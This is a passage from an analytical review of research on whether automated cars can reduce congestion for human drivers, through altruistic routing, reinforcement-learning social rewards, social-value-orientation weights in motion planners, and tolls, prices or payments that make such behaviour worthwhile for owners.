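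On other networks, altruistic cars can make traffic worse. In one of Yi and Wei's examples, four winding routes share some of their links, and a fifth, direct road has very little traffic of its own. From the parameters they list, a trip takes 13.9 time units at the user equilibrium. Counting both its own trip and the delay to others, a car adds 18.3 units to total travel time on the direct road and 18.8 on the best winding route. The first altruistic cars therefore take the direct road, which lengthens their trips by 4.41 units each. Human drivers then change routes, but together they save only 4.38 units for each car that left. Total travel time therefore rises slightly, even though the altruistic cars' passengers have accepted trips almost a third longer. It continues to rise until about 5 per cent of the cars are automated.

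The error is assuming that nobody else will react. A Stackelberg planner would foresee the rearrangement and could leave the cars on their old routes. Yi and Wei also show that a central controller that chooses at the same time as the human drivers, without anticipating them, does no better than altruistic cars acting separately, at least when delay rises ever more steeply with traffic. The gain therefore comes from anticipating human drivers, which requires a good model of how they choose.

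### Fleets that route for themselves

Automated cars that are not told to take the long way may simply choose the quickest road better than people do. In Jamróz and colleagues' simulation, drivers learn over 200 days. Each driver has a fixed personal preference between the roads and updates an estimate of each road's travel time, giving 80 per cent weight to the old estimate and 20 per cent to the latest experience. A centrally controlled fleet then replaces some of the drivers. Each day, it predicts exactly how many of the remaining drivers will take each road before dividing its own cars between the roads.

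A small fleet that minimised its own total travel time sent every car along the short road, which was quicker because some human drivers prefer the long road for reasons of their own. The fleet's passengers gained and the remaining human drivers lost. When the fleet made up more than about a quarter of all cars, it sent some of its cars the long way, because crowding the short road would have delayed many of the others. Both groups then did better than before the fleet arrived, and the human drivers gained more.

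Fleets that minimised everyone's travel time did the opposite. Small ones sent all their cars along the long road, so their passengers lost time while human drivers saved it. Both groups were better off only when the fleet made up most of the traffic. A large enough fleet reached the system optimum, but travel times then varied more between individuals.

These results depend on the fleet's perfect forecast and on a network with two roads. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *URB*, tested whether automated cars could learn good routes without such a forecast. The benchmark has 29 real road networks with realistic demand, and they ran experiments on three: the small French town of St. Arnoult, the larger Provins, and Ingolstadt in Germany. After simulated human drivers had settled into their habits, automated cars replaced 40 per cent of them and trained for 6,000 simulated days with one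 of four reinforcement learning algorithms. Two of the algorithms rewarded each car for its own travel time and two for the average time of the automated group.

Human travel times rose in every case, and the automated cars mostly did badly too. Only one algorithm beat the human drivers it replaced, in two of three runs in St. Arnoult. The automated cars' average trip there fell from 3.15 to 3.12 minutes, while human trips rose to 3.25. A much cruder method, which needs no training and sends each car along the route that would be quickest on empty roads, gave the automated cars 3.01 minutes there. The benchmark shows that learned routing can slow human drivers, but much of the slowdown may come from cars that learned poorly, and a more capable selfish fleet could have a different effect.

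Learning is difficult partly because every car's best route changes while the others are still experimenting. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, tried to make learning easier by adding a penalty for the delay each car causes. On a small test network with two routes, the penalty helped both groups. With one of the algorithms, average trips fell from 62.0 to 57.7 seconds for automated cars and from 64.4 to 51.1 for human drivers. But on that network the user equilibrium and the system optimum are the same, so no passenger has to take a worse route for the good of the others, and the experiment couldn't show what happens when individual and common interests conflict.

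### Pricing other people's time into the reward

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated real road networks, where the interests do conflict, with 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins. Each vehicle makes one trip a day at a fixed time and chooses among four routes. For the first 300 days, all the drivers are human and learn from experience. Some are then replaced by automated cars with the same origins, destinations and departure times, which train for 10,000 days, or about 27 years of daily trips. The results come from a further 100 days with no learning.

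Automated car i receives the reward

r_i = −e_i − β × m_i,

where e_i is its own travel time, m_i is its marginal cost and β sets the weight of other people's time. To find m_i, the researchers run the same day again without car i, keeping every other car on its route, and add up how much faster or slower everyone else's trip becomes.

Suppose one route takes a car 240 seconds and delays other drivers by 100 seconds in total, while another takes 245 seconds and delays them by 20. A selfish car (β = 0) takes the first. With β = 0.1, the rewards are −250 and −247, so the car takes the second route, which adds five seconds to its own trip and saves the other drivers 80.

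The table gives the results for Ingolstadt with 40 per cent automated cars. Each figure is the percentage reduction in travel time compared with before the automated cars arrived, so a negative figure means slower travel. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three repetitions of the experiment.

| Who carries the social reward | Human drivers | Automated cars | All |
|---|---|---|---|
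| Nobody (β = 0) | −1.66 ± 0.19 | +3.74 ± 0.75 | +0.50 ± 0.41 |
| All automated cars (β = 0.1) | −1.06 ± 0.17 | +3.79 ± 0.71 | +0.88 ± 0.39 |
| The most influential 50% | −1.17 ± 0.18 | +3.78 ± 0.72 | +0.81 ± 0.39 |
| The most influential 40% | −1.25 ± 0.17 | +3.78 ± 0.73 | +0.76 ± 0.38 |
| The most influential 10% | −1.50 ± 0.19 | +3.78 ± 0.74 | +0.61 ± 0.40 |
| A random 10% | −1.60 ± 0.18 | +3.75 ± 0.72 | +0.54 ± 0.39 |

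Selfish automated cars made human drivers 1.66 per cent slower, and the social reward reduced this to 1.06 per cent. This difference of 0.60 percentage points is more than three times the standard deviation, so it is probably real. Psarou and colleagues also report that the automated cars are better off when they act socially, but the evidence for this is much weaker, because their gain of 0.05 points is only about a fifteenth of the standard deviation. The gain for all traffic, 0.38 points, is about one standard deviation.

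The repetitions may differ mainly in ways that affect every row alike, such as which drivers switched to automated cars. If so, a small difference between rows could be more consistent than the standard deviations suggest, and comparing the rows within each repetition would show whether it is. Psarou and colleagues do report the same direction of change in both cities and at every share of automated cars they tried. The safest reading is that a light social reward left the automated cars no worse off on average.

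All these effects are small in absolute terms. Human trips in Ingolstadt averaged 4.2 minutes in the URB experiments, so 0.60 points is about a second and a half. The social reward undoes only about a third of the harm to human drivers, so they are still worse off than before the automated cars arrived.

In Ingolstadt, raising β, the weight on other people's time, from 0.1 to 0.2 improved human travel times by another 0.1 points but worsened those of the automated cars by 1.3 points and those of the traffic as a whole by 0.5. At β = 0.5, both the automated cars and the whole system did worse still. In Provins, the gap between the two groups closed as β rose to 1, but the system also did worse at that value.

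This is odd, because β = 1 should be the ideal weight for minimising total travel time. Car i's own time plus its marginal cost equals the total for all vehicles minus the total without car i, and car i's choice of route can't change the second quantity. So if the other cars' routes are fixed, a car that maximises its reward at β = 1 also minimises total travel time. The most likely explanation for the poor results is that the cars didn't learn well. Each learns separately, and the marginal cost adds up small changes in more than a thousand other trips, so the signal is probably noisy, and a larger β amplifies the noise. The cars may also have settled on a set of routes that no car could improve by switching alone, but that several could improve by switching together. In either case, the experiment doesn't show that giving more weight to other vehicles' travel time is inherently wasteful.

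### The few who carry the cost

Calculating the marginal cost takes one extra simulation per automated car per day, or 4.14 million runs for the Ingolstadt experiment. To save computation, Psarou and colleagues also gave the social reward only to the cars whose choices matter most. They sampled 800,000 combinations of routes and ranked the cars by how much the average total travel time varied with the route each one took. Giving the reward to the top 40 per cent kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers and needed 40 per cent fewer extra runs, even counting the samples.

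The averages for automated cars barely change between the rows of the table, but they conceal a growing difference within the group:

| Share with the social reward | Cars with the social reward | Selfish automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential 50% | +3.51 ± 0.74 | +4.05 ± 0.70 |
| Most influential 40% | +3.30 ± 0.75 | +4.10 ± 0.72 |
| Most influential 10% | −0.18 ± 0.70 | +4.21 ± 0.74 |
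| Random 10% | +3.45 ± 0.70 | +3.78 ± 0.72 |

When only the most influential 10 per cent of cars had the social reward, those 41 or so cars lost the entire benefit of automated routing, while the selfish automated cars were 4.21 per cent faster than the human drivers they had replaced. The gap of 4.39 points, or 11 seconds on a 4.2-minute trip, is about six times the standard deviation, so unlike the average gain for automated cars it can't plausibly be chance. The influential cars may have different travel times for other reasons, so a stricter test would compare the same cars under the social and selfish rewards. When a random 10 per cent had the social reward, the gap was only 0.33 points, well within one standard deviation.

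These passengers are in much the same position as those on Pigou's road A. A change of −0.18 per cent is indistinguishable from zero, so they travel about as fast as before. Others benefit from their restraint, and they could probably save time themselves by choosing their own fastest route. Their 11 seconds save the average human driver about 0.4 seconds compared with fully selfish routing, and the other automated cars about 1.2 seconds.

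Psarou and colleagues hold human drivers' habits fixed once the automated cars arrive. In a real city, people would move onto the roads that the automated cars had left, as they do in the two-road example, and could cancel part of the benefit. Training the automated cars on real streets instead would take decades at one trip a day. An earlier position paper, *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), warns that such training could also destabilise traffic, and that no accurate model of how people choose routes exists to replace it.

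Passengers can also leave the fleet. In one version of their simulation, Jamróz and colleagues let drivers join the fleet or go back to driving themselves, depending on the travel times they expected. Fleets that served only the human drivers kept the fewest cars. Fleets that minimised everyone's travel time had slightly smaller market shares than fleets that minimised only their own, and fleets that deliberately slowed the human drivers down had the largest.

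## Can a vehicle's planner weigh its own interest against everyone else's?

A designer can combine both interests in a single objective and choose a weight for each. This is the most common remedy for the regulating vehicle's losses, and the social reward in the routing experiments worked this way. The method is easy to implement, but the weights only set how much time the vehicle can lose for each minute it saves others, and don't limit its total loss.

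### One objective for two interests

Let r_self be a vehicle's own reward from a manoeuvre and r_others the reward of the vehicles around it. The simplest combined objective is

w × r_self + (1 − w) × r_others,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Robotics researchers often use another form, which they borrow from social psychology. Social value orientation (SVO) measures how a person prefers to divide a reward between themselves and someone else, and psychologists express it as an angle, φ. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, give a driver the objective

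cos φ × r_self + sin φ × r_others.

At 0° the driver is egoistic and considers only their own reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and counts both rewards equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and ignores their own. Negative angles describe competitive drivers, who gain when others lose. Between 0° and 90°, the two forms rank manoeuvres identically if tan φ = (1 − w)/w. The routing reward that gave other people's delay a weight of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 6°.

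In a hypothetical example, an automated car is in the slow lane of a motorway when another car comes down the ramp. The software can choose among three manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Seconds lost by the automated car | Seconds lost by other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed, so that the merging car has to brake | 0 | 12 |
| Ease off slightly | 2 | 5 |
| Slow down early and open a wide gap | 8 | 1 |

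The software multiplies the first loss by cos φ and the second by sin φ, adds them, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest score:

| φ | Keep speed | Ease off | Wide gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | Keep speed |
| 30° | 6.0 | 4.2 | 7.4 | Ease off |
| 60° | 10.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | Wide gap |

Easing off delays the car by two seconds and saves the others seven, so the planner chooses it once tan φ exceeds 2/7, at about 16°. Leaving the wide gap delays the car by another six seconds and saves the others another four, so the planner switches to it above about 56°. The drivers together then lose nine seconds instead of seven. Beyond 45°, more altruism can therefore make traffic worse.

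### Two planners that count only their own costs

Chen and colleagues cite two works, by overlapping teams, as attempts to serve both the vehicle and its neighbours, but neither includes the neighbours in its objective.

In the first, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, plan the motion of one automated car that can cruise, change lanes and join a closely spaced platoon of automated cars. Every 0.4 seconds, the software looks for the smooth path over the next ten seconds that minimises

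fuel price × energy used + value of time × time taken.

The energy term covers air resistance, rolling resistance, gradient and acceleration, and is 10 per cent lower in a platoon. The path must also stay within limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, and keep a safe gap. The weights trade the car's own fuel against its own time, so φ is zero in SVO terms.

Liu and colleagues simulated a two-lane motorway of 10.8 kilometres, with 25 random runs for each combination of traffic and controller. They compared the planner with a standard car-following formula driving the same car, and also measured the average cost for 30 vehicles behind it. The table shows how fuel use changed when time had no value and the car could neither change lanes nor join a platoon.

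| Traffic | Fuel used by the automated car | Fuel used by the vehicles behind |
|---|---|---|
| Free flow | Lower | Lower |
| Onset of congestion | Lower | No significant change |
| Congested | Lower | Higher |

In congestion, where a regulator would be most useful, the car saved at its neighbours' expense. But when it joined platoons and had to stay in each one for at least six kilometres, the vehicles behind it used less fuel than with the car-following formula in all three kinds of traffic. In one example trip at the onset of congestion, the automated car's fuel cost fell from 30 to 22 cents per 10 kilometres, and that of the car directly behind it fell from 35 to 23 cents.

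Most of these advantages disappeared when Liu and colleagues valued time at $20 an hour. In congested traffic, the automated car's total cost was then about the same with every controller. In free flow, two versions of the planner raised the neighbours' costs. At $20 an hour, the eight or nine cents of fuel saved in the example are worth only about 16 seconds of time.

A planner that considers only its own vehicle doesn't always benefit that vehicle. In free flow, the version that could change lanes but not join platoons used more fuel than the car-following formula, because a planner that looks ten seconds ahead can underestimate how much fuel a lane change will use.

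The simulated neighbouring vehicles are also unusual in that all of them are connected and share their movements, and those outside platoons keep at least 3.5 seconds apart. That gap limits a lane without platoons to about 1,030 vehicles an hour, less than half the capacity of the Dutch motorway lane described earlier. Platoon members follow at 0.55 seconds, so platoons probably free up more road space in this simulation than on a real motorway.

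The second work deals with the short planning horizon. Liu, Masoud and colleagues, in *A Markov Decision Process Framework to Incorporate Network-Level Data in Motion Planning*, add a Markov decision process, a model of decisions made in sequence when each outcome is partly random. They divide the road into pieces. The state records the car's position, its lane and any platoon it belongs to, how congested each lane is, and how many nearby vehicles can form platoons. At the start of each piece, the software chooses a lane, a route and whether to join a platoon, so as to minimise

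V(state) = cost of the next piece + α × expected V(next state).

V is the lowest expected cost of the rest of the trip, and α is the discount factor on future costs. The cost of a piece combines the car's own fuel and time with a penalty for the discomfort and risk of changing lanes. The software solves this problem in advance and stores the answers in a table. The 2020 planner then works out the accelerations.

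In an example trip as congestion began, the 2020 planner moved the car into the left lane, later moved it back, and then had it repeatedly join and leave platoons. The new framework moved the car left early and kept it there. The car joined only two platoons and stayed in them longer.

Liu and colleagues used the 2020 planner as their baseline and valued time at $10 an hour. On the two-lane motorway, the automated car's costs fell further as α rose in all three kinds of traffic, but its neighbours saved significantly only in free flow. When the researchers varied the simulation settings, both the car and its neighbours generally saved at the onset of congestion too, but neither did in congested traffic.

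They conclude that a handful of such cars could act as traffic regulators. Their experiments offer little support for this, since only one car at a time used the framework, and the framework's model assumes that the car's actions do not change the overall state of traffic. Software built on that assumption can't plan to clear a jam. It can plan smooth driving for the car's own benefit, which sometimes also helps the drivers behind.

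A larger share of automated cars might spread the benefit more widely. *Optimization-Based Path-Planning for Connected and non-Connected Automated Vehicles* (2021) reports simulations in which average delay fell as the share of optimally controlled vehicles rose, and even manually driven vehicles benefited.

### Estimating the weight from human drivers

Schwarting and colleagues use φ mainly to predict other people. An automated car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic needs to know whether the next driver will slow down. If it assumes that everyone is selfish, it waits until the road is clear. Their method works as follows:

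1. Learn from recordings of human driving how much drivers care about factors such as delay, comfort and distance from other cars.
2. For a range of values of φ, predict the path the other driver would take if each driver responded as well as possible to the others.
3. Compare the predictions with the driver's actual path. The value of φ that fits best is the estimate.
4. Predict the driver's next movements from that estimate, and turn when it is safe.

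The predictions were tested on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. Compared with a baseline that predicted each vehicle separately, the error was 5 per cent lower when the model treated all drivers as egoistic, 18 per cent lower with the best fixed angle, and 25 per cent lower when the model kept updating its estimate of the angle. Merging drivers were more competitive than those already on the motorway.

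The estimate is useful for prediction but weaker as a measure of generosity, because a driver who slows down out of caution may follow the same path as one who wants to help. The psychology experiments that Schwarting and colleagues cite are better evidence on motives. In those experiments, about half of people were classed as prosocial and 40 per cent as individualistic.

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could set the automated car's own angle, or that it could vary with the situation, becoming more competitive during a merge, for example. They want the car to be predictable to other drivers, which needn't mean that it makes sacrifices. Some of the same researchers later studied junctions. In *Sharing is Caring*, Buckman, Pierson and colleagues (2020) let a coordination policy swap cars' places in the queue instead of serving them first come, first served, so one car in each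 swap moves back.

### Lane changes that spare the cars behind

The regulating vehicle's loss is easiest to see when a single manoeuvre is simulated with different weights on its own interest and that of others. *Hierarchical automatic lane-changing motion planning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulates an automated car that must move into a lane just ahead of ten human drivers, all travelling at 25 m/s. Each vehicle's loss combines jerk with the difference between its speed and its desired speed. The planner minimises w times the car's own loss plus (1 − w) times the followers' loss.

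| Weight on the car's own loss (w) | Car's loss | Followers' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.42 | 28.64 | 50.06 |
| 0.5 | 26.94 | 17.70 | 44.64 |
| 0.1 | 36.79 | 14.14 | 50.93 |

With w = 1, the automated car is purely selfish, and the first follower has to slow suddenly to about 15 m/s. With w = 0.5, the automated car speeds up to 28 m/s during the manoeuvre and then returns to 25 m/s, which leaves more room behind it. The automated car's loss rises by 26 per cent and the followers' loss falls by 38 per cent. The lane change adds 11.8 seconds to total travel time instead of 14.2. At w = 0.1, total travel time is slightly worse than at w = 1.

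Li and colleagues report that the total loss is lowest when w is 0.5 or 0.6. This follows largely from the formula, because giving two losses equal weight is the same as minimising their sum. Their use of a weighted average for the followers' losses matters more, because at w = 0.5 it makes the ten drivers together count as much as the one automated car. Adding up the followers' losses instead would favour a more considerate manoeuvre at the same weight.

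The pattern also held in a simulation that started from a real, recorded lane change with three cars behind. The automated car's loss rose by 16 per cent, and the followers' fell by 13 per cent.

*Pareto-optimal lane-changing motion planning in mixed traffic* (Li, Li and Ni, 2021) uses a genetic algorithm to find a set of compromises instead of just one. These form the Pareto front, where no one can do better without someone else doing worse. The front can include compromises that no weight would select. Suppose the car on the motorway had a fourth option that delayed it by five seconds and the others by four. No other option would be better for both sides, but at any angle either easing off or the wide gap would have a lower score, so the planner would never choose the fourth.

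Total costs fell by between 10.94 and 48.66 per cent in the tests. But a manoeuvre can be on the Pareto front without being a Pareto improvement over selfish driving. The best manoeuvre for the car itself is also on the front, and every other point there has a higher cost for the car. Somebody still has to choose a point, and that choice determines how the costs are divided between the car and the other traffic.

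### Automated cars trained to make way

Groups of automated cars can open a gap that no single car could. In an example from *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021), one automated car slows down and holds back the traffic behind it while two others speed up to make space for a merging vehicle.

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, train cars to do this with reinforcement learning. Each car receives the reward

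cos φ × own reward + sin φ × (sin θ × reward of other automated cars + cos θ × reward of human drivers).

The second angle, θ, sets how much weight the car gives each of the two groups. Where both groups count, the researchers set it to 45°, reasoning that both kinds of vehicle carry people or goods and neither deserves priority. A car's own reward depends on its speed, the distance it covers and how smoothly it drives. Nearby human drivers count for more than distant ones, and a successful merge earns a bonus. The researchers trained the cars on 15,000 simulated episodes and tested them on 2,000 new ones.

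Toghi and colleagues report that a well-chosen φ, between complete selfishness and complete selflessness, improves safety and traffic flow for the group, although some automated cars lose utility. The cars already on the motorway lose out, and the merging vehicle benefits most.

By design, human drivers give up less than automated vehicles do. An earlier study, *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021), assumes as a worst case that every human driver is egoistic. Toghi and colleagues give their simulated human drivers a range of orientations based on measured data, but still don't rely on them to help. This is prudent for safety, but it puts the burden of cooperation on the owners of automated cars.

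Toghi and colleagues also designed the scenario so that no automated car could open the gap alone, and they left out episodes in which the merge was easy or the automated cars had no chance to help. Excluding those episodes makes training more efficient, but the benefit on an ordinary day would be smaller, since many merges need no help.

Later researchers have applied the same idea to other manoeuvres. *RACE-SM* (2024) uses SVO in the reward for a car merging from a ramp, with angles between 0° and 90°, so the car is never rewarded for harming others. A designer still has to choose the angle, as with φ in *Learn2Drive*.

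### What a weight leaves unprotected

At 45°, the software will delay its passengers by 59 seconds if that saves other drivers 60. At 10°, it will delay other drivers by five seconds to save its own passengers one second. The formula therefore allows a large loss to either side if the other side gains enough.

Small losses can also add up, because the software applies the weight to each decision separately. If the car on the motorway eases off for 30 merging vehicles in one trip, it loses a minute, even though each decision left traffic as a whole better off.

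The meaning of a weight also depends on the units. In the example, the car eases off once φ exceeds 16°, but the threshold would be 87° if the designer measured the other drivers' loss in minutes and the car's own in seconds. This dependence on units is harder to avoid when the planner combines different quantities. Li and colleagues divide jerk by 8 m/s³ and speed differences by 25 m/s to make them comparable, but other reasonable constants could lead to a different manoeuvre with w still at 0.5.

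Converting everything to money would put it in the same units, but would not determine how much weight an owner should give to strangers' interests. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024), a representative survey in Germany, suggests that this weight should be more than zero. Participants chose manoeuvres for automated cars in pictures of traffic situations, and were willing to take risks themselves for the benefit of other road users. These were hypothetical choices about risk, so they are weak evidence of how many minutes people would give up on their daily commute.

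A designer could cap the vehicle's loss. This cap would be a participation constraint, which a weighted sum does not include.

### Why a tuned weight can still help both

The case for weighting other drivers' interests is that most drivers should save time in the long run if every car uses the same weight and drivers sometimes give way and sometimes benefit. In the motorway example, easing off delays one car by two seconds and saves others seven. Making room is also partly self-protection, because a merge that goes wrong can delay or injure the people in the car that refused to make room.

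Simulations give this argument some support. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compares five strategies for courteous driving and reports that courteous vehicles could benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic. For two of the strategies, making all vehicles equally courteous was more effective than spreading the same average courtesy unevenly. The routing experiments in Ingolstadt are consistent with this, since the social reward disadvantaged cars most when only the most influential tenth had it.

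The argument is weakest when automated cars are rare, because human drivers don't have to return the favour. It also fails for owners whose route always puts them in the same role, such as a commuter who passes a busy ramp every morning but never merges from one.

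## Could payments, tolls or rules make regulating worthwhile for the owner?

In simple models, a toll can leave every driver better off if the money is returned to them. Payments, tolls and rules change what is worthwhile for the owner, whereas a weight in the planner changes only what the software does, and an owner who dislikes the result can switch it off. Most research on such incentives concerns route choice.

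### A toll on the crowded road

A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay they cause to others. In Pigou's example, the toll leads half the drivers to take road A and half to take road B. The trip on B then takes 30 minutes and the toll is worth another 30, which together equal the hour on A, so nobody has a reason to switch. The average trip takes 45 minutes.

At this point no driver has gained anything. Those on A still need an hour, and those on B have exchanged 30 minutes of travel for a toll of the same value. The whole gain is in the toll revenue. If an hour is worth $18, the toll is $9 and the revenue comes to $4.50 per driver. Suppose the authority refunds that sum to everyone, whichever road they took:

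| | Road A | Road B |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Toll | None | $9 |
| Refund | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Total cost, converted to time | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

Everyone is now better off than at the user equilibrium, where every trip took an hour. Even drivers who care little about saving time are better off, because road A still takes an hour and they also receive the refund. On real roads, the slower route also takes longer as more drivers use it, so this gain is no longer guaranteed.

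A government that can't toll human drivers could instead pay owners of automated cars to have them take the slower road. In Jamróz, Akman and colleagues' example of a short and a long road, sending 400 automated cars down the long road saves the 600 human drivers about 2,520 minutes a day in total. The automated cars' passengers lose about 940 minutes compared with before regulation, so the gain is large enough to make up their loss. But the short road is now about 6.5 minutes quicker than the long one, and payments that removed the temptation to switch would have to be worth about 2,620 minutes, slightly more than the human drivers gain. An owner who decides every morning needs this larger payment, while one who signs up for a year might accept a payment that only makes up the loss.

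### Separate prices for automated and human-driven cars

The classical guarantee that marginal-cost tolls minimise total travel time requires every driver to face them. Yi and Wei point out that it fails when only automated cars are tolled. Those cars then choose routes as altruistic ones would, which can raise total travel time on some networks. Suppose that only the 30 per cent of cars that are automated pay the toll in Pigou's example. Road B would take them 42 minutes and carry a toll worth another 42 minutes, so they all take road A. The human drivers save 18 minutes each without paying, and the toll raises no money to give to the people who moved.

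Charging everyone raises a different problem, because an automated car that follows closely takes up less road than a human-driven one and so delays others less. Lazar and Pedarsani (2021), in *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, give each type of vehicle its own toll:

toll for a vehicle type on a road = a × (total traffic on the road in the best arrangement),

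where a is the extra delay that one vehicle of that type causes to each vehicle on the road. They prove that these tolls bring total travel time down to the minimum on any network, if delay rises in a straight line with traffic.

A small case with two mirror-image roads shows why one common toll isn't enough. On road 1, a human-driven car adds twice as much delay as an automated one, and on road 2 the reverse is true:

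time on road 1 = 2 × human-driven traffic + automated traffic

time on road 2 = human-driven traffic + 2 × automated traffic

In an example with two roads and one unit each of human-driven and automated traffic, both roads take 2 hours if all the human-driven cars are on road 1 and all the automated cars are on road 2, so nobody gains by switching. If the two groups swapped roads, every trip would take one hour. The best toll that charges both groups the same lowers total travel time only from 4 to about 3.9, because any toll that pushes human drivers off road 1 also keeps automated cars from moving there. With separate tolls, a human driver pays 2 on road 1 and 1 on road 2, so travel time plus toll comes to 4 for staying and 3 for moving. The tolls for automated cars are reversed, so the two groups swap roads and total travel time falls to 2. On less symmetrical networks, the gap between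 the outcome under common tolls and the best routing can grow without limit, according to *Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019).

Lazar and Pedarsani also prove that the difference between the two prices can be as small as one likes when drivers choose only between parallel roads. In the example, swapping one car of each type between the roads speeds up both roads equally, so even the smallest surcharge for being on the wrong road makes cars keep swapping until every car has moved. They suggest creating the difference with random gifts or public messages. The proof assumes that drivers act on a difference of a penny, which is doubtful.

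These tolls require a planner who knows the whole network and the demand on it. A toll based only on the current traffic on each road needs less information, but it can leave the cars stuck in a poor arrangement. Lazar and Pedarsani's worst case is at least 9 per cent above the minimum when one type of car takes up twice the space of the other, and 33 per cent above it when one takes up four times the space. Fairness and privacy are also concerns. Human drivers would probably pay more than the users of automated cars, who may be wealthier, and the toll system must identify what kind of car each person drives. A lower toll for taking up less space also rewards people for owning an automated car, whether or not it regulates traffic.

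### Selling the slow route at a discount

An automated taxi service can charge different prices for different routes without any toll equipment. Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, model a service that offers every customer the same menu of travel times and prices, one for each of several parallel roads. Customers choose an option or decline and walk, and human drivers take the quickest road. The software learns how each customer trades time against money from answers to multiple-choice questions. It then sets prices to minimise

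average travel time − θ × number of vehicles travelling per second,

while the operator earns at least a minimum profit.

The weight θ matters because the easiest way to shorten the average trip is to price people off the road. In a simulation with 0.4 human drivers and up to 1.2 taxi customers a second, the best selfish routing gave an average trip of 126 seconds. With θ = 1, prices cut this to 90 seconds, but only about 3 per cent of the would-be customers travelled. With a very large θ, nearly all of them travelled, and the average trip took 111 seconds.

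Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 21 people aged 19 to 60. Each answered 40 questions and later chose from the priced menu for five imaginary networks. The table compares average travel times with the same number of vehicles on the road.

| Network | Best selfish routing (minutes) | With prices (minutes) | Lowest possible (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
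| 3 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| 5 | 69.9 | 34.8 | 34.7 |

Prices roughly halved the average travel time in two networks and brought it close to the minimum in three. On the first network, where the roads were short, most participants preferred to walk. The operator earned $3.85 a second instead of the predicted $11.11, and the average travel time excludes people who walked.

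This is direct evidence that some people will accept a slower route for less money, though they made their choices on a questionnaire and only 21 people represented all customers. It is weaker evidence that customers gain. An operator can make the slow route attractive by raising the price of the fast one, and although the operator is sure to profit in the model, customers are guaranteed only the option of walking instead.

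### Priority as payment

An authority can also use waiting time instead of money. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) describes automated junctions where each vehicle's timestamp decides its turn. The planner shifts the timestamps so that cars on an unpopular route go through earlier and cars on a popular one later. In Pigou's example with half the drivers on each road, moving 15 minutes of waiting from road A's drivers to road B's would make every trip 45 minutes long. Real junctions rarely have that much waiting to redistribute, so the method suits routes that differ by seconds or a few minutes.

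The scheme needs automated junctions along the route and drivers who have learned how long each route takes on average. A car with an early timestamp may be stuck behind one with a later timestamp in the same lane, so some vehicles receive the wrong delay on a given day. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* treats these errors as random and assumes they average out over many trips.

Access to a reserved lane would also reward the owner with saved time, but a car can't calm the ordinary lanes while it drives in a separate one. The reward would have to come elsewhere on the trip, for instance by letting the car skip the queue at a ramp meter. If that saved a minute, it would make up for the 54 seconds that the regulating car lost to cut-ins in the earlier motorway example. The drivers waiting at the ramp would be delayed, and they may not be the ones who benefit from smoother traffic.

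### How much the payments would buy

Paying a few owners to regulate traffic may not reduce delay at all. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* models a weaving ramp, a stretch of motorway where an entrance lies just before an exit, so vehicles entering and leaving have to cross paths. Through traffic can stay in the outer lane or move inwards to avoid the conflict. The automated cars choose lanes to minimise everyone's delay, and human drivers then adjust to minimise their own. As the automated share rises, total delay falls only at certain thresholds and stays the same between them. An authority that pays for more regulating cars therefore reduces delay only if their share reaches the next threshold.

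The model with the short and long roads also has a threshold, at about 245 automated cars. If the authority paid anyone who took the long road, it would also pay people who had always taken it.

Where payments do help, they can be very small. In the Ingolstadt experiments by Psarou and colleagues, about 41 influential cars took some 11 seconds longer per trip than the selfish automated cars. If time is worth $18 an hour, compensating them would take 5.5 cents per car, or about $2.30 a day in total. Going by the averages, the other vehicles gained time worth roughly $3.50, although that gain is smaller than the variation between repetitions. A payment system would therefore have to cost less than about a dollar a day to run. The owners being paid would also learn that their choice of route matters unusually much, which would give them a good reason to ask for more.

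### Fleets that bear part of their own congestion

A company with many cars on the same road has its own reason to regulate, because some of the cars it delays belong to it. Suppose one company runs all the automated cars in Pigou's example, 30 per cent of the traffic, and wants to minimise their total travel time. Moving a car to road A lengthens that trip but speeds up the company's other cars on B. The company does best by sending half its cars along each road. Road B then takes 51 minutes, so human drivers save nine minutes, half of what they would save if every automated car took road A. The company's own passengers average 55.5 minutes instead of 60.

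Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025), in *When Competition Helps*, work out what happens with several competing fleets. When all the traffic belongs to fleets of equal size, their result gives these figures:

| Number of equal fleets | Share of traffic on road B | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 |
| 2 | 67% | 46.7 |
| 4 | 80% | 50.4 |
| 10 | 91% | 55 |

A single owner of all the traffic would reach the system optimum without a toll, but this effect weakens as fleets get smaller. Waymo, with fewer than 300 cars per city on average in 2026, bears hardly any of the delay its cars cause.

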